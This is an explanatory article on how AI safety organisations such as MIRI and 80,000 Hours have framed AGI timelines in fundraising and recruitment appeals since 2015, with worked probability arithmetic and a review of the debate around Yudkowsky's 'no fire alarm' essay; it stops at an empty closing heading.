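# How AI safety organisations have used AGI timelines to raise money and recruit people, 2015–2026

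## What an urgent appeal claims and how it can be checked

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm, through technical research, policy work and public campaigning. Many organisations in the field depend on donations, and all of them need people who will commit years to the work. They appeal for both in donation drives, career guides, course pages and job advertisements. In many of these appeals, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive soon, so the reader should give, apply or change careers now.

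Some people make real sacrifices in response to urgent appeals. Kairos, an organisation that brings newcomers into the field, reported in mid-2026 that some were dropping out of university to start work and others were leaving well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. So it matters whether those making the appeals believe the dates they give, and whether the dates are reliable.

### Who asks, and for what

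The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the oldest organisations in the field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and by MIRI's account he saw the danger only later. For years its staff worked on the mathematics of alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that fit human values. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to AI development, and its appeals are mostly for money.

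80,000 Hours gives free career advice and wants its readers to change careers. In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) puts the dangers of advanced AI well ahead of every other problem. Its reach is large for a charity of this sort. Its website had reached over 10 million readers by early 2026, and more than 3,000 people say they moved to a higher-impact path because of its advice.

University AI safety groups ask for less at first, perhaps an evening a week of reading and discussion, and hope that some members will make a career of AI safety. Kairos has a scheme called Pathfinder to support the students who run these groups. *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder fellowship* offers organisers mentors and money for expenses such as computing and pizza. Fellowship programmes then ask for weeks or months of supervised research. The largest, SPAR, also belongs to Kairos. It received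 6,000 applications for its mid-2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the technology, also employ safety teams and advertise for researchers to join them. The recruitment routes overlap. A reader commenting on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, the announcement of a video channel, followed the careers link from one of the videos and found that three of the top five jobs were at those three companies.

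### What the date is a date of

Readers can learn little from an AGI forecast unless they know how the forecaster defines AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Four academics at UC San Diego argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that AGI is already here, as Erika Johnson reported for the university. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term because experts use it so differently that she thinks it confuses more than it clarifies.

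Survey researchers prefer the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its meaning also varies. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a 2014 survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked about something much harder to achieve, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is now the standard meaning in surveys, though the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work such as plumbing. Superintelligence, which MIRI mainly warns about, is a higher standard still: AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Someone could consistently expect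 AGI in 2032 and HLMI in 2045.

A timeline is a forecast of when one of these milestones will arrive. Careful forecasters spread probability over many years, though people often give a single year. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. The early-arrival probability is the chance that it arrives by a chosen year in the near future, and this can be substantial even when the median is far off.

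In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows how little a single year conveys about a forecast. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most probable year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and he gives at least a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that doubles the pace of science. Even so, he told Robert Wiblin in August 2026 that he could not rule out its arrival within nine months.

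### Kinds of urgency

Date urgency is the claim that people should act now because AGI may arrive by a stated or implied near date. In this invented example, the whole argument depends on the date: "AGI could be here by 2030. Apply for our summer fellowship while there is still time to make a difference."

Preparation urgency is based on how long the work takes, even if the date of AGI is unknown. For example, "Nobody can tell you when AGI will come. But it takes ten years to train a good researcher, so we have to start training them now." Toner recalls that the usual argument in the years before ChatGPT was close to this. Very advanced AI might be only ten or twenty years away and getting ready could take decades, so people should begin. Her version includes a rough date, but it relies mostly on how long preparation would take.

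Funding-window urgency is the claim that money or effort is worth more now than later because of the state of the field or the organisation. For example, an organisation might say that four researchers will join this year if it can pay them, and that by 2035 governments will fund the work and a donor's gift will hardly count. MIRI's *Why Now Matters* (2015) is close to a pure case. A reader can test such a claim by looking at hiring plans and other funders' budgets. A survey of when AI researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has almost no bearing on it.

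Fundraisers also use incentives and deadlines that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI points out on its donation page that many employers match their staff's gifts, and charities of every kind remind donors that the tax year is about to end. An appeal to give before 31 December is therefore not evidence of what anyone thinks about AGI.

Some urgent claims include no date. In its current description of itself, MIRI refers to an emergency and warns that alignment is not on track to be solved before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. This warning compares the pace of alignment research with the pace of AI development. It could be true whether smarter-than-human AI is ten years away or thirty, so it cannot be checked just by waiting for a particular date to pass.

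### Three checks

A reader can compare a dated claim with the organisation's own published forecast, with outsiders' forecasts from the same month, and with what later happened. The claim may overstate, match or understate how near or how certain AGI is relative to each of these.

The best test of an appeal's candour is to compare it with the organisation's own forecast, which can show that the appeal understates what the organisation believes. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours writes that AI able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks will likely exist by 2040, "and potentially much sooner". It explains in a footnote that it chose a conservative date so that the page would not go out of date quickly, and asks readers not to take the date as its current view. The comparison is limited because many organisations have never published a forecast, and one employee's numbers on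 a blog do not commit the rest of the staff.

An appeal has to be compared with outside forecasts from the same month, or near it, because forecasts change so fast. According to Ord, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. Toner notes how far the burden of proof has shifted since 2016, when a writer spent 8,500 words defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. An appeal that seemed extreme then might have seemed cautious by 2025. Comparison is getting easier because some panels now repeat their questions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is to spend three years collecting probabilities from experts, the public and forecasters with good records.

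Comparing an appeal's forecast with what later happened is often the weakest way to check it. If 2030 passes without AGI, that will count against an organisation that called AGI likely by then, but it will not show that one that gave it a 10% chance was wrong, since that forecast also gave a 90% chance of no AGI. People who disagree about what AGI is will also disagree about whether it has arrived. In the meantime, researchers can score forecasters on shorter-term questions, such as the next year's test results for AI models, as Epoch AI did in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

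One reason to look beyond an organisation's own numbers is that its appeals bring in more money and applications when readers feel urgency. Critics have charged in print that this incentive distorts the timelines themselves. *The Economist*, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims about AI came "with at least one eye on marketing".

### A worked example

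Suppose that in 2026 an organisation publishes a forecast that gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045. Its fundraiser is choosing between three phrases.

"AGI may arrive by 2030" is consistent with the forecast, but "may" would fit a probability of 2% or 60% equally well. A reader who takes it to mean "probably" will misunderstand what the organisation thinks.

"AGI is likely by 2030" runs far ahead. By the organisation's own numbers the odds are nine to one against.

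If "decades" means at least two, the forecast gives the claim that "AGI is decades away" a roughly even chance of being true, since its median is 2045 and two decades from 2026 is 2046. A straight line between the two published points gives about a one in four chance of AGI within ten years. Without a qualifier, the phrase therefore puts AGI later than the forecast supports. "Probably more than a decade away" would be fair, as would printing the numbers.

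On this forecast it may look like exaggeration to build a whole appeal around 2030. It need not be. The value of a piece of work depends on how likely each case is and also on how much the work would achieve in that case. Say that work done now is worth five times as much if AGI comes by 2030 as it is otherwise, because few people will have had time to help. The early case then carries 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 units of value and everything else carries 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. Out of 1.4 units in all, the early case holds about 36%. In general, with an early-arrival probability *p* and a multiplier *m*, its share is

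*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

With a multiplier of nine, the unlikely early case would account for half the value. An organisation that expects AGI in the 2040s could therefore still reasonably devote a large part of its effort to preparing for AGI in 2030.

Funders have long acted on the probability that advanced AI will arrive early. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the background to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's plan to make AI risk a major priority that year, and left the full reasons to a later post. He saw no basis for confidence about timelines, but wrote that there was at least a 10% chance, within 20 years, of AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He said that the cause would have ranked lower without that belief.

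The argument for a multiplier such as five goes back at least to *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, which Cotton-Barratt wrote at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2015. He reasoned that if nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it, so an extra unit of work counts for less the more others will do. Extra work therefore counts for less if AI comes late, because far more safety work will have been done by then. He took the median of a few colleagues' estimates, which put AI within 20 years at 0.22 times as likely as AI in the 50 years after that. The late problem was expected to receive ten times the resources, and present-day work to be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early one. Multiplying these figures (0.22 × 1.5 × 10) makes extra work on early AI about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

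The inputs were uncertain. Five people's estimates of the resource ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, which is enough by itself to move the result from about a half to about ten. Cotton-Barratt also built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later. In that model, the late case came out ahead by roughly half. He concluded only that the early and late cases were of similar value and that people might be neglecting the early one.

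*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay, applies the same idea to one person's choice of whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. It starts from an estimate that 15% of the decisions that matter for AI, weighted by importance, will be made before 2029. Applying a multiplier of three to that period and one third to the years after 2036 raises the share to 44%, and the degree, which had looked worth taking, no longer does. The conclusion depends on the multipliers, which the essay acknowledges may be "totally wrong" because they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

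Other arguments support a small multiplier, or even one below 1. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), point out that if AGI is further off, money and the number of trained people have time to grow, and understanding has time to improve. For reducing the risk of an AI takeover, they think experienced people who can start at once probably do the most good in scenarios where AI research becomes fully automated within a few years. They favour somewhat later scenarios for donors, because large sums are hard to spend well quickly. They also rate outreach to students as much less valuable if that automation comes by the end of 2027. If they are right, a very near date is a better reason to ask working researchers for their time than to ask donors for money, and a rather poor reason to start a student group.

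The serious objection to this weighting is that it can justify an urgent appeal whatever the organisation believes about timelines. If the probability of early arrival is only 1% but the multiplier is fifty, the early case still holds 34% of the value. Outsiders can't observe the multiplier, so an organisation that wants to talk about 2030 can always choose one that justifies doing so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly complained that Anthropic and other AI companies reason that AGI "could be coming soon", conclude that they had better be at the frontier, and then push it forward.

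The objection is right about what the arithmetic can be used to excuse, but the arithmetic only supports a choice of what to work on. It doesn't justify calling a 10% chance likely. An organisation can publish both the 10% and the factor of five. A donor who thinks the factor is closer to two can then calculate that the early case accounts for about 18% of the value, and decide whether that is still enough reason to give now.

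## 2015–2016: MIRI asks for money now without naming a near date

In the summer of 2015, MIRI told its donors that this was a critical moment for the field, without giving them a probability of early AGI or a multiplier to apply to it. Nate Soares (2015), who had just become executive director, announced a drive with five funding targets, from $250,000 to $6 million. The lowest would let MIRI hire one to three researchers on top of the two already due to join its team of three. With $6 million, it would build a second research team to take a different approach to alignment. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 people, enough to pass the first two targets and more than MIRI had raised in any earlier drive.

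Soares mentioned the timing of AGI once, in the version for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. He wrote that most top AI researchers expect software to start to rival and surpass human intelligence across the board "sometime this century" if the field keeps advancing. He was reporting other people's expectations, and the phrase covered any date in the next 85 years. On its own blog, MIRI asked for the same sums without giving any date for AGI.

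Soares's phrase "time is of the essence" referred to the field's momentum, though a hurried reader could easily have misread it. In January the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had brought safety groups together with prominent academics and company researchers in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, and then a grants programme with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. Soares feared that the new interest would fade within a few years or go entirely to short-term projects, such as making drones and driverless cars safer.

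He used the phrase again in *MIRI’s 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), the version for the discussion site LessWrong, this time about making the most of MIRI's new opportunities. Donors who commented there didn't mention an AGI date either. One was pleased with the past year's developments, and another gave $540 towards the target that would pay for specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science.

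This is mostly funding-window urgency, but the Forum version also has some preparation urgency. Soares argued that superintelligence might follow quickly once AI reached the human level, because funding could surge, insights could build on each other, or AI systems could speed up AI research. Developers probably can't add safety at the last minute, so by the time superintelligence looks imminent, there may be too little time left to prepare. This argument is about as strong if superintelligence arrives in 2090 as if it arrives in 2030.

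During the drive, MIRI itself raised the question of why anyone should start safety work so early. In *When AI Accelerates AI*, a post from 3 August, it conceded that its case for safety work didn't establish when smarter-than-human AI would be developed, and that the earlier researchers start, the more likely they are to work on the wrong things. A donor who expected AGI in 2090 would have had good reason to raise the second point as an objection.

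### $10 million now or $20 million later

Soares argued for giving immediately in *Why Now Matters*, which MIRI published on 20 July. He wrote that he would very likely take $10 million today over $20 million in five years. At that rate, a donor who invested the money to give later would have to earn about 15% a year to break even.

Soares's first reason was that some very big funders might enter the field within five years. The US National Science Foundation looked as though it might start funding AI safety research, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, already had some money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Soares admitted that public funding might never come, or might go to the wrong projects, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology. But his guess was that money would be much easier to find by 2020, so a gift would do the most good before then.

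The second reason was the timing of MIRI's growth. Researchers did not yet agree on how to approach the long-term problems, so a small group could influence the methods and research agenda of the whole field. Soares expected MIRI to expand substantially at some point, and he thought that if it waited until 2018 to begin, instead of starting in 2015, it could miss several big opportunities.

Soares's two stated reasons have to account for nearly all of the discount, unless he also thought AGI was likely to arrive within the five years. Suppose the only thing wrong with later money is that AGI might arrive first and make it useless. If the probability of AGI within the five years is *p*, the later $20 million is worth 20 × (1 − *p*) million in expectation, which is less than $10 million only if *p* is more than a half. A 10% chance would only bring it down to $18 million. Luke Muehlhauser,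 who had run MIRI until that June, wrote in October that he was confident AI would not reach the human level within ten years, and Soares never hinted that he held a very different view.

The first reason looked sound within a year. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)* (2016), an invitation to question MIRI's staff online, lists a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy among the year's big news.

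The second reason is much harder to check, because early influence is only worth funding if the organisation steers the field well. Open Philanthropy published a critical review of MIRI's research alongside the grant, and its staff doubted that MIRI's main line of work would help with alignment. A donor could have agreed with Soares that 2015 was a turning point and still funded another organisation.

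### From "50+ years" to "15 years away, or 150"

MIRI ran a second drive that December, with targets from $150,000 to $6 million. It told donors that smarter-than-human AI "may be 50+ years away" but that there were reasons to begin work early, which is a plain example of preparation urgency. MIRI later put the total for the year's two drives at about $960,000, so the winter one must have raised roughly $330,000. The only hard deadline was unrelated to AI. For two days, a poker player matched gifts made through a partner charity's page, up to $50,000.

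Andrew Critch, a new MIRI researcher, made a more personal appeal in *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*. He worried that academics would spend the new safety money on research they had already planned. He thought MIRI was unusual in looking for problems that nobody had noticed yet, and he was concerned about losing "5 years of lead time" if it couldn't keep growing.

The five years are Critch's guess at how long other researchers would take to pick up MIRI's habit of looking for flaws, though out of context they sound like a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Such a delay would matter more if AGI were close, but Critch didn't say it was. He was worried about who would shape the field as money came in.

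In the autumn of 2016, MIRI finally included a near date, alongside a very distant one. Soares wrote that smarter-than-human AI is hard to predict and could be "15 years away, or 150 years". He added that progress would probably accelerate as AI approached human ability, leaving little time to change research direction near the end. The uncertainty is part of the argument, because waiting for a clearer sign is risky if nobody can tell whether there are 15 years left.

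MIRI wanted to raise at least $750,000 from this drive and had about 14 months of spending in reserve. Some regular donors were giving less than usual, and by the end of October it had raised $589,248 from 251 people. Soares then made another funding-window claim, telling supporters that gifts in December and January would have an especially large effect on hiring plans for 2017 and 2018. Further donations had closed the gap by 22 December.

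### What MIRI and Open Philanthropy had published on timelines

The natural comparison for these appeals is MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), which Muehlhauser wrote while he was still in charge. He was responding to several commentators who had offered dates within a single week, including Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones*, who thought that AIs would be as smart as humans by 2040.

Muehlhauser didn't offer a date of his own. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 study guide to Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, summarises his reasoning. He suspected that surveys of experts were of little use, because they sampled too many optimists and because research on forecasting suggested that experts are bad at this kind of prediction. Extrapolating from the falling price of computing power didn't help much, since software seemed to be the bottleneck and software often improves unevenly.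 Events such as a collapse of society or a change in the incentives for developing AI could also greatly slow or speed up progress.

So he advised against being confident either that human-level AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100. Anyone who was sure of either, he wrote, "is pretending to know too much". Two days later, the blogger Singularity Utopia (2013) quoted the passage in *Everything Free* and disagreed, certain that human-level AI would exist by 2045 and thinking it might come by 2030. MIRI could have used such enthusiasts' near dates to raise money if it had wanted to.

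The 2016 wording fits this post well. Soares's 15 years is within Muehlhauser's 30 and his 150 is beyond Muehlhauser's 100, so he was telling donors much the same thing in fewer words. The winter wording, "may be 50+ years away", doesn't contradict the post but fits it less well, because Muehlhauser had warned against confidence in either direction and donors read only about the distant possibility.

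After he moved to Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) gave 70% odds in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was between 10 and 120 years away. By HLMI he meant roughly a machine that could match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, even if it cost up to 10,000 times as much. He called the estimate unstable, and might well have said 15 to 90 years if asked on another day.

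He also took surveys more seriously than in 2013, or at least one survey, in which the median answer from highly cited AI scientists was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050. Compared with that figure, Soares's "sometime this century" was a cautious summary of researchers' views.

MIRI cited Open Philanthropy for the range of 15 to 150 years. By then, Open Philanthropy had also published Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He relied more on long conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys, whose respondents he suspected of answering off the cuff. (Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.) The three researchers were going through the main unsolved problems in AI and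 had found none that clearly needed decades of trial and error. Karnofsky pointed out that they were his friends and not a representative sample.

His estimate was for "transformative AI", meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system could qualify without matching people at everything, for instance by greatly speeding up a few important sciences. The chance of AGI in the same 20 years should therefore be somewhat lower than his figure. Coefficient Giving, the same grantmaker under its present name, restates his estimate in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

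MIRI could have published this number but didn't. The phrase "15 years away, or 150 years" gives no probability for either date. Spreading Karnofsky's 10% evenly, with the same chance each year, gives about a 7.6% chance within the first 15 years. By that estimate, donors who read the phrase as even odds between the two dates would have overestimated the chance of early AGI several times over, and donors who dismissed 15 years as rhetorical exaggeration would have underestimated it.

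### Did staff expect AGI sooner than the appeals suggested?

There is some evidence that MIRI planned for the possibility that AGI would arrive soon. In the 2016 appeal, Soares sketched how things might go well and mentioned that MIRI also did research that would be useful in "less optimistic scenarios". When a reader asked for examples, a MIRI researcher replied that one of its agendas, on aligning advanced machine-learning systems, started from a fairly pessimistic scenario in which "perhaps we won't have much time before AGI" and the technology might be hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day. According to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, half of the research team had begun work on the new machine-learning agenda that year.

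But an organisation that gave early AGI only a 10% chance could still reasonably put half of its researchers on it if that scenario's multiplier was high enough. The comment shows that MIRI took short timelines seriously enough to assign staff to them, but not whether the researcher thought them 10% likely or 60%. In 2017 MIRI moved its estimate earlier, though that doesn't establish what its staff believed a year before.

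In 2013, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both close to MIRI, argued online about when AI would reach human level. Shulman wrote that his median for loosely human-level AI was near the end of the century, if no catastrophe stopped progress first. When Yudkowsky asked for a year, Shulman averaged his recent estimates and got 2083. Yudkowsky was astonished and found such a late median unreasonable. He said that if he believed it, he would put almost all of his time and funding into launching the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. He said he might still work on AI, but he would be writing mostly for his successors.

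Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought the date should change what people did with their money, and MIRI's appeals two years later gave donors very little information about it. But he offered no median of his own in that exchange, and someone who rejects 2083 could accept 2060. The two of them also disagreed so widely that MIRI would have struggled to print a single figure for everyone. The description "milder than some staff believed" is probably right for Yudkowsky and the winter appeal, which used the phrase "50+ years". It is harder to defend for autumn 2016, when the text mentioned 15 years.

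A MIRI researcher described the pessimistic scenario publicly, in the comments under the appeal. Soares, replying to the same question, wrote that there was nothing very public on the subject yet and that MIRI's published output in this area lagged behind its private research.

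## 2017: The argument that no warning will come before AGI

MIRI's appeal in the autumn of 2016 gave donors a range of 15 to 150 years for the arrival of AGI and no way of narrowing it. A year later, Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that there would probably be no clear sign that AGI was close until it was too late for the sign to be much use. He was responding to people who thought it too early to work on AI alignment and preferred to wait until AGI was visibly close. MIRI opened its October newsletter with the essay and used it again in its December fundraiser.

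### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with a well-known experiment from *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room through a vent. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three unsuspecting students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, although the smoke became thick enough to make them cough. Students sitting with two actors told to look unconcerned reported it 10% of the time.

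If three people each had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and acted independently, at least one would report it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in 38% of the eight groups. That is a small sample, but the general finding has held up: people are more likely to help when alone than in company. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, call it one of the most robust phenomena in social psychology.

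Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who seem calm for the same reason, so everyone concludes there is nothing to worry about.

He then argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to act. He couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire, so he considered an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. But everyone hears an alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

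He thought that many people who called themselves too uncertain about AGI to act were in the same position as the students. He suggested a test for someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years and finds that too uncertain to act on. The person imagines that everyone on Earth gives the same 50% and agrees on what to do about it. If acting then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what held them back.

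### Why he expected no alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky's next premise was that even leading experts often can't tell when a technology is close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, though he wasn't saying that "fifty years" always turns out to mean two.

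Most researchers are also worse placed than Wright or Fermi to predict a breakthrough. The people with the best ideas determine when it comes, and everyone else must guess what they know. Researchers tend to judge how hard the remaining work is by the tools they already have. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go for a single computer science graduate with current tools to do in a week anything the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

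As evidence, he described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60%, and within months a new one reached about 70%. He acknowledged that the Winograd prediction still stood when he wrote, but he thought that people who struggled to say what would be impossible in two years should not be confident about what would be impossible in ten.

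This doesn't quite follow, because people can know that a project will take more than ten years without knowing which parts will be finished in two. Yudkowsky's answer is that to know AGI is decades away, researchers would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and they are unlikely to know this until they are nearly done.

He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 121 years, while those asked the very similar question of when machines could do every task gave the same chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were producing numbers they had no basis for. In the comments, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI suggested that the first group, who had already given dates for a series of particular jobs, may have pushed each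 answer later to stay consistent with the last. That explanation makes the respondents look less foolish, but a 77-year gap is still a problem for anyone who relies on such surveys, including MIRI, which had told donors in 2015 what most top researchers expected.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that any sign short of AGI itself will be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly learned that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. He took AlphaGo's later mastery of the board game Go more seriously, but people could draw the same conclusion about Go. He therefore argued that people who wait for general agreement will start work on AI safety too late to help much, if they start at all.

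In MIRI's early days, he had seen that people who planned to donate "next year" were quite often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. He began advising students who meant to donate later in life to give about $5 every three months in the meantime, never to the same organisation twice in a row. He suggested that researchers who meant to work on alignment later spend a couple of hours every six months on the best plan they could think of, and publish it even if it wasn't good enough.

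### What the argument supports

Yudkowsky argued that preparation was urgent without giving a date for AGI. He borrowed an illustration from Stuart Russell, the textbook author, who said that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it right away. Yudkowsky thought that hardly anyone could predict AGI's arrival more than a year or two ahead, and that he couldn't either.

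Some readers still treated the essay as evidence about when AGI would arrive. One commenter wrote that it had raised their probability of short timelines "from very low to plausible". Another said only that they would stop waiting for warning signs, which was the conclusion Yudkowsky had argued for. The first commenter's change of view was partly justified, since someone who had been nearly certain that AGI was far away had just read several reasons to be less certain. But the lack of an alarm is no evidence that AGI is near, because if Yudkowsky is right, there would be no alarm in 2017 whether AGI was five years away or fifty.

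Garrabrant illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls, and should still expect to need 20 more just before the 1 appears. That forecast is reasonable each time because no roll gives any information about the next.

The die also helps show how much the argument depends on the chance of AGI. Suppose the chance is the same each year, no warning ever comes, and the safety work takes ten years.

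| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of finishing in time, starting now | Chance of finishing in time, starting in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 46% |
| 1% | 90% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98.5% |

If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a five-year delay lowers the chance of finishing in time by about 14 percentage points. At 0.1% a year, the delay lowers it by half a point, and a donor could reasonably spend the money on something else first. The psychology of the smoke-filled room is the same at all three rates in the table, so it doesn't show whether a donor should wait.

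Yudkowsky needed to show only that any warning would be too short to finish the work, not that there would be no warning at all. If everyone agreed five years ahead that AGI was coming, a three-year project could wait until then, but a ten-year project would have to start earlier. He gave no estimate of how long alignment would take.

The work also has to be useful. If there is a one in four chance that research done now will apply to the AGI that companies eventually build, the 14 points shrink to between three and four. Yudkowsky pointed to three published research agendas to show that there was work to do in 2017. Two of them came from MIRI, whose main line of work Open Philanthropy's staff already doubted. MIRI's later turn to campaigning does little to support the case that this early work was needed, though it doesn't settle who was right.

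### Doubts about Wright and Fermi

In *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), a reply to Yudkowsky and Toby Ord, Michael Aird re-examined Yudkowsky's historical cases, some of which Ord had also used. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when pressed put the chance at 10%. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so a single case can't show that he was badly calibrated. Wright's estimate of fifty years was a private remark, made once during years of work. More broadly, Aird argued that a handful of famous failures, picked because they were failures, are weak evidence of how often experts are wrong.

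In the comments on Aird's post, one reader replied that a listener who takes "remote" to mean one in a million is misled just as badly, whatever Fermi privately meant. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought that even hand-picked cases could be informative. If history contains only about a hundred technologies as important as flight and nuclear weapons, and those two surprised nearly everyone, then the chance that the next one will too is at least about 2%.

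That number is modest, and the anecdotes probably can't support a much higher one. They show that a leading expert can be wrong about the next few years in their own field, which counts against anyone who was certain in 2017 that AGI was far off. But they don't help a donor judge whether the chance is 2% or 40%. Fermi's 10% also matches the figure that persuaded Karnofsky, so a "remote possibility" can be ample reason to prepare.

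### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, wrote the fullest reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021). She strongly agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but disputed his account of how people respond to danger, starting with how they respond to fires.

Grace pointed to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person sitting with actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then moved quickly once a person in a vest told them to go. If alarms reliably made it socially safe to leave, this shouldn't happen. Grace thought alarms work in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory, anyone who stays will have to argue with the authorities. They also give nervous people a reason for leaving that they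 can cite instead of their own nerves.

Grace wasn't sure that fear of looking afraid explained the result of the original smoke experiment either. The students who failed to report the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. People are just as reluctant to wear a cape in public or to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, though neither would make them look scared. Grace suspected a more general reluctance to stand out, in which case a group might also be slow to act on good news.

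On AI, she mainly disagreed with the picture of a crowd sitting still until a fire alarm goes off. In her experience, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and concern builds or fades from there. She thought societies had dealt with several dangers this way. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer, others investigated, and a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted bans on the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA also began with a few biologists and grew until they held a conference on it, though some colleagues objected throughout.

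A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* found very little evidence that people coordinate well before a disaster, as opposed to after it, and cited COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl. This list and Grace's are both selective, and neither shows how often people act in time. Grace's examples do refute the strong claim that groups never act on ambiguous evidence. But gradual escalation takes time, and she admitted that it didn't look obviously sufficient for AI. In a footnote, she said she suspected that coordinated action on AI would come too late.

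On the practical point, Grace was closer to Yudkowsky than the argument about fire alarms suggests, but they differed on what an individual should do. She didn't think anyone should rush into AI safety merely because no alarm would ever sound. She advised people to look at the evidence as it came in, assume they were somewhat biased towards doing nothing, and correct for that. She also pointed out that people build fire alarms, so researchers could build one for AI by choosing a measurable threshold in advance and getting institutions to agree on what they would do when a system crossed it.

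### Would it justify worrying about anything?

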